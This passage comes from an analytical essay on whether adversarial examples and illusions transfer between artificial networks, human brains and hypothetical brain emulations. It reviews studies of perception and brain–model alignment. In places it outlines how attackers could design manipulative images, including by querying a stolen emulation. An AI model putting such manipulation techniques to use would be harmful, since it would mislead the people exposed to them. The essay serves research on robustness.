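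The rotated responses also predicted activity in the other person's voxels, with an average correlation of 0.35, compared with 0.43 for predictions from that person's own responses. However, the researchers first processed every person's scans with the same kind of encoder, which they acknowledge may have contributed to the match. Each voxel also averages over many neurons, so fMRI can't detect the finest differences between brains. The human evidence therefore supports premise 1 for broad patterns of response, but provides little evidence about details that an attack might exploit.

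### Illusions as shared weaknesses

Visual illusions are better evidence of shared exploitable structure, because one input can mislead many people. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line with ends that branch outwards, like >—<, looks longer than an equally long line with arrowheads, like <—>, even to people who have measured both.

Some quirks come from the way the visual system is built. Bowers and colleagues point out that each eye has a large blind spot, which people don't notice because the visual cortex fills in what is missing. Someone with different experiences would still have these blind spots.

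Experience may affect how strongly people see other illusions. In the 1960s Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits tested the Müller-Lyer illusion in more than a dozen societies. People in Evanston, Illinois, judged the two lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while the illusion had almost no effect on San foragers in the Kalahari. The researchers suggested that people become susceptible by growing up among buildings with straight edges and square corners. If so, growing up in different surroundings can nearly remove a susceptibility that is common elsewhere.

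In 2025 Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone disputed that explanation. They pointed out that some other animals see the illusion, and that children born blind see it soon after surgery gives them sight. They also questioned the older cross-cultural data. Their evidence makes it unlikely that buildings create the illusion, although culture could still change its strength.

Susceptibility also varies within a society. In 2011 Samuel Schwarzkopf, Chen Song and Geraint Rees found that two illusions of size were weaker in people with a larger primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. In 2017 Lukasz Grzeczkowski and colleagues tested each person on several illusions and found that susceptibility to one poorly predicted susceptibility to another. An attacker who failed with one illusion could therefore try another on the same person.

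Differences in how strongly an illusion affects people can still protect some members of a population. An attack that works only when someone misjudges a length by at least 10 per cent will succeed on a person whose error is 20 per cent and fail on one whose error is 2 per cent. But these differences give little protection if the attacker needs only a small error or can strengthen the illusion by exaggerating the drawing.

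Minds of a different design may not be affected by an illusion at all. Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026) describes an illusion that shifts how primate brains represent positions in space but doesn't have this effect on artificial vision networks. A population of emulated people and other AI systems might therefore share fewer illusions than a population of emulated people alone.

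### Human judgements of images made to fool networks

Illusions are usually drawings that people designed for other people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether attacks developed on artificial networks also work on people. They altered photographs to make ten image networks give a chosen wrong answer, such as "dog" for a cat. They changed each colour value by 32 steps out of 255, which is enough for people to notice, and gave the networks an added layer that blurred pictures roughly as the eye does.

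Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by patterns that interrupted further processing, and then had to choose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog". As a control, the researchers turned some alterations upside down before adding them to the photograph. The flipped alterations changed the photograph by the same amount but fooled the test networks less than 1.5 per cent of the time.

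People made more mistakes with the real attack than with the upside-down one. A later analysis of an experiment with the same design, and apparently the same participants, estimated the increase at about 4 to 9 percentage points. The attack also influenced which mistake people made. When the picture showed something else, such as an aeroplane, and people had to answer "cat" or "dog", they chose the attacker's answer more than half the time, which damage to the picture alone wouldn't explain.

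The alterations generally didn't fool people who had unlimited time. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the brain's many feedback connections, which the networks lacked, may correct the error given enough time. Alternatively, they suggest, people with unlimited time may be just as vulnerable, but to attacks that nobody can find using networks without feedback.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found a small effect when people had no time limit. They showed people two altered versions of one photograph, for example of an omelette, and asked which looked more like a cat. Each of the three main experiments had nearly 400 participants, and the alterations ranged from 2 to 16 steps.

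In the experiment with the strictest control, the researchers altered one version of an image towards the class in the question and the other towards a different class. With a change of only 2 steps, people picked the version altered towards the class in the question 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A network that hadn't helped to create the images picked it 85.3 per cent of the time. Across all sizes of change, people picked it about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

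People had to choose one of the two pictures even if neither looked like a cat, and they made relatively few errors when asked to name a single altered picture. The effect is a slight bias that matters mainly when many people face a close choice. If a million people would otherwise split evenly, a shift of 2 percentage points would change 20,000 choices. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that someone might use the effect to make a politician's photograph look more trustworthy, but they didn't test this.

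Images from two very different network designs influenced people, so Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the effect to subtle patterns in natural images and not to a resemblance between the networks and the brain. This fits the view of Ilyas and colleagues that many adversarial examples rely on patterns in the data, which any mind that learns from the same world might pick up. People seem to give those patterns much less weight than networks do.

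An earlier dispute shows how much such results depend on the choices people are offered. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often guess what label a network would give to images designed to fool it, including images that looked like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and images. When they controlled the choice of images and answers, agreement fell almost to chance, which suggests that people were making educated guesses from features such as colour. This objection applies less to Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments, in which both options came from the same photograph.

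### How closely networks match brains

Huh and colleagues suggested that brains may be converging on the same representations as artificial networks. The evidence so far is mixed. Patrick Mineault, a neuroscientist and AI researcher, lists several gaps between brains and artificial networks in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (2026).

Image networks account for only about half of the variation in the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, which helps primates recognise objects, and that share has barely risen in ten years. Among networks that classify images with more than about 70 per cent accuracy, the more accurate ones predict these responses less well. Mineault sees no sign that more training data will explain the rest of the variation.

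Brains and networks also differ in geometry. Researchers can predict a brain's responses from a network's activations more easily than the reverse, which suggests that networks contain features with no counterpart in the recorded neurons. The reverse prediction works better for networks trained to resist attacks, so some of the extra features may be the fragile ones that attackers exploit. If so, that would help explain why attacks on networks affect people so little. Mineault adds that brains and networks could still share a small core of strong features, the ones that common similarity measures mainly detect.

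Brains also seem to handle motion differently from artificial networks. In *Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI*, Kar (2026) disrupted the appearance of moving objects while preserving their motion. People and macaque neurons tolerated this well, but most video-recognition networks didn't. Networks that learn by predicting what happens next matched the brain most closely, though none reproduced how its responses changed from moment to moment.

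For language models, *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies and concluded that the evidence supports convergence. Several of the studies found that larger models match brain responses better. But in one study, this advantage shrank or reversed after the researchers controlled for the larger models' extra dimensions. Gröger and colleagues identified a similar problem in comparisons between networks. López-Cardona and colleagues therefore seem too confident about the effect of size.

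Some companies and universities are now training networks directly on brain data. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars on this. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) describes a model that predicts brain responses to almost any sight or sound. On the cleanest data, its predictions correlate at about 0.4 with the group's responses, according to The Goan's *Predicting the brain is not understanding it*. For people who were not in its training data, the model also predicts the group's average response better than most of their individual scans do.

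An attacker could use such a model in place of a person to design an attack. Veerabadran and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a network to match face-sensitive neurons in macaques, then used it to alter pictures. The visible alterations influenced both monkeys and people as the network predicted. But a model that predicts neurons' responses well doesn't necessarily let researchers control them. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that leading models that seemed equally good at predicting monkeys' neurons differed in how well researchers could use them to create images meant to make the neurons fire at chosen levels.

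### From people to emulated brains

Nobody has emulated a human brain, so nobody has tested whether an attack on one emulation works on another. People are an imperfect substitute for both separately trained networks and copies of an emulated person. They have nearly the same genome and develop in similar ways, so their similarities don't show that learning about the same world is enough to make minds alike. Separately trained networks have no such shared inheritance beyond their design. People also differ from copies of an emulated person, which would all start with identical connections.

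Copies would also begin with the same memories. Two strangers may both misjudge the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion, but they trust different people and fear different things. A message forged to look like it came from the original's sister could deceive every new copy, but would mean nothing to most other people. Copies would therefore probably differ less than ordinary people do, at least until they have lived apart for a long time.

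The small effects of adversarial images on people are weak evidence that emulations would be safe from such attacks, because researchers designed those images on artificial networks that only partly resemble the brain. Someone who stole an emulation could design images on it directly, calculate how each change to a picture affected its responses, and reset it after every attempt. Among artificial networks, Wang and colleagues' small attack was far more effective on the network it was made for than on other designs. If human brains have similar weaknesses that attacks on artificial networks rarely find, an emulation would make them much easier to discover. If feedback connections are what protect people, an accurate emulation should keep that protection, provided it has enough time to look at the image.
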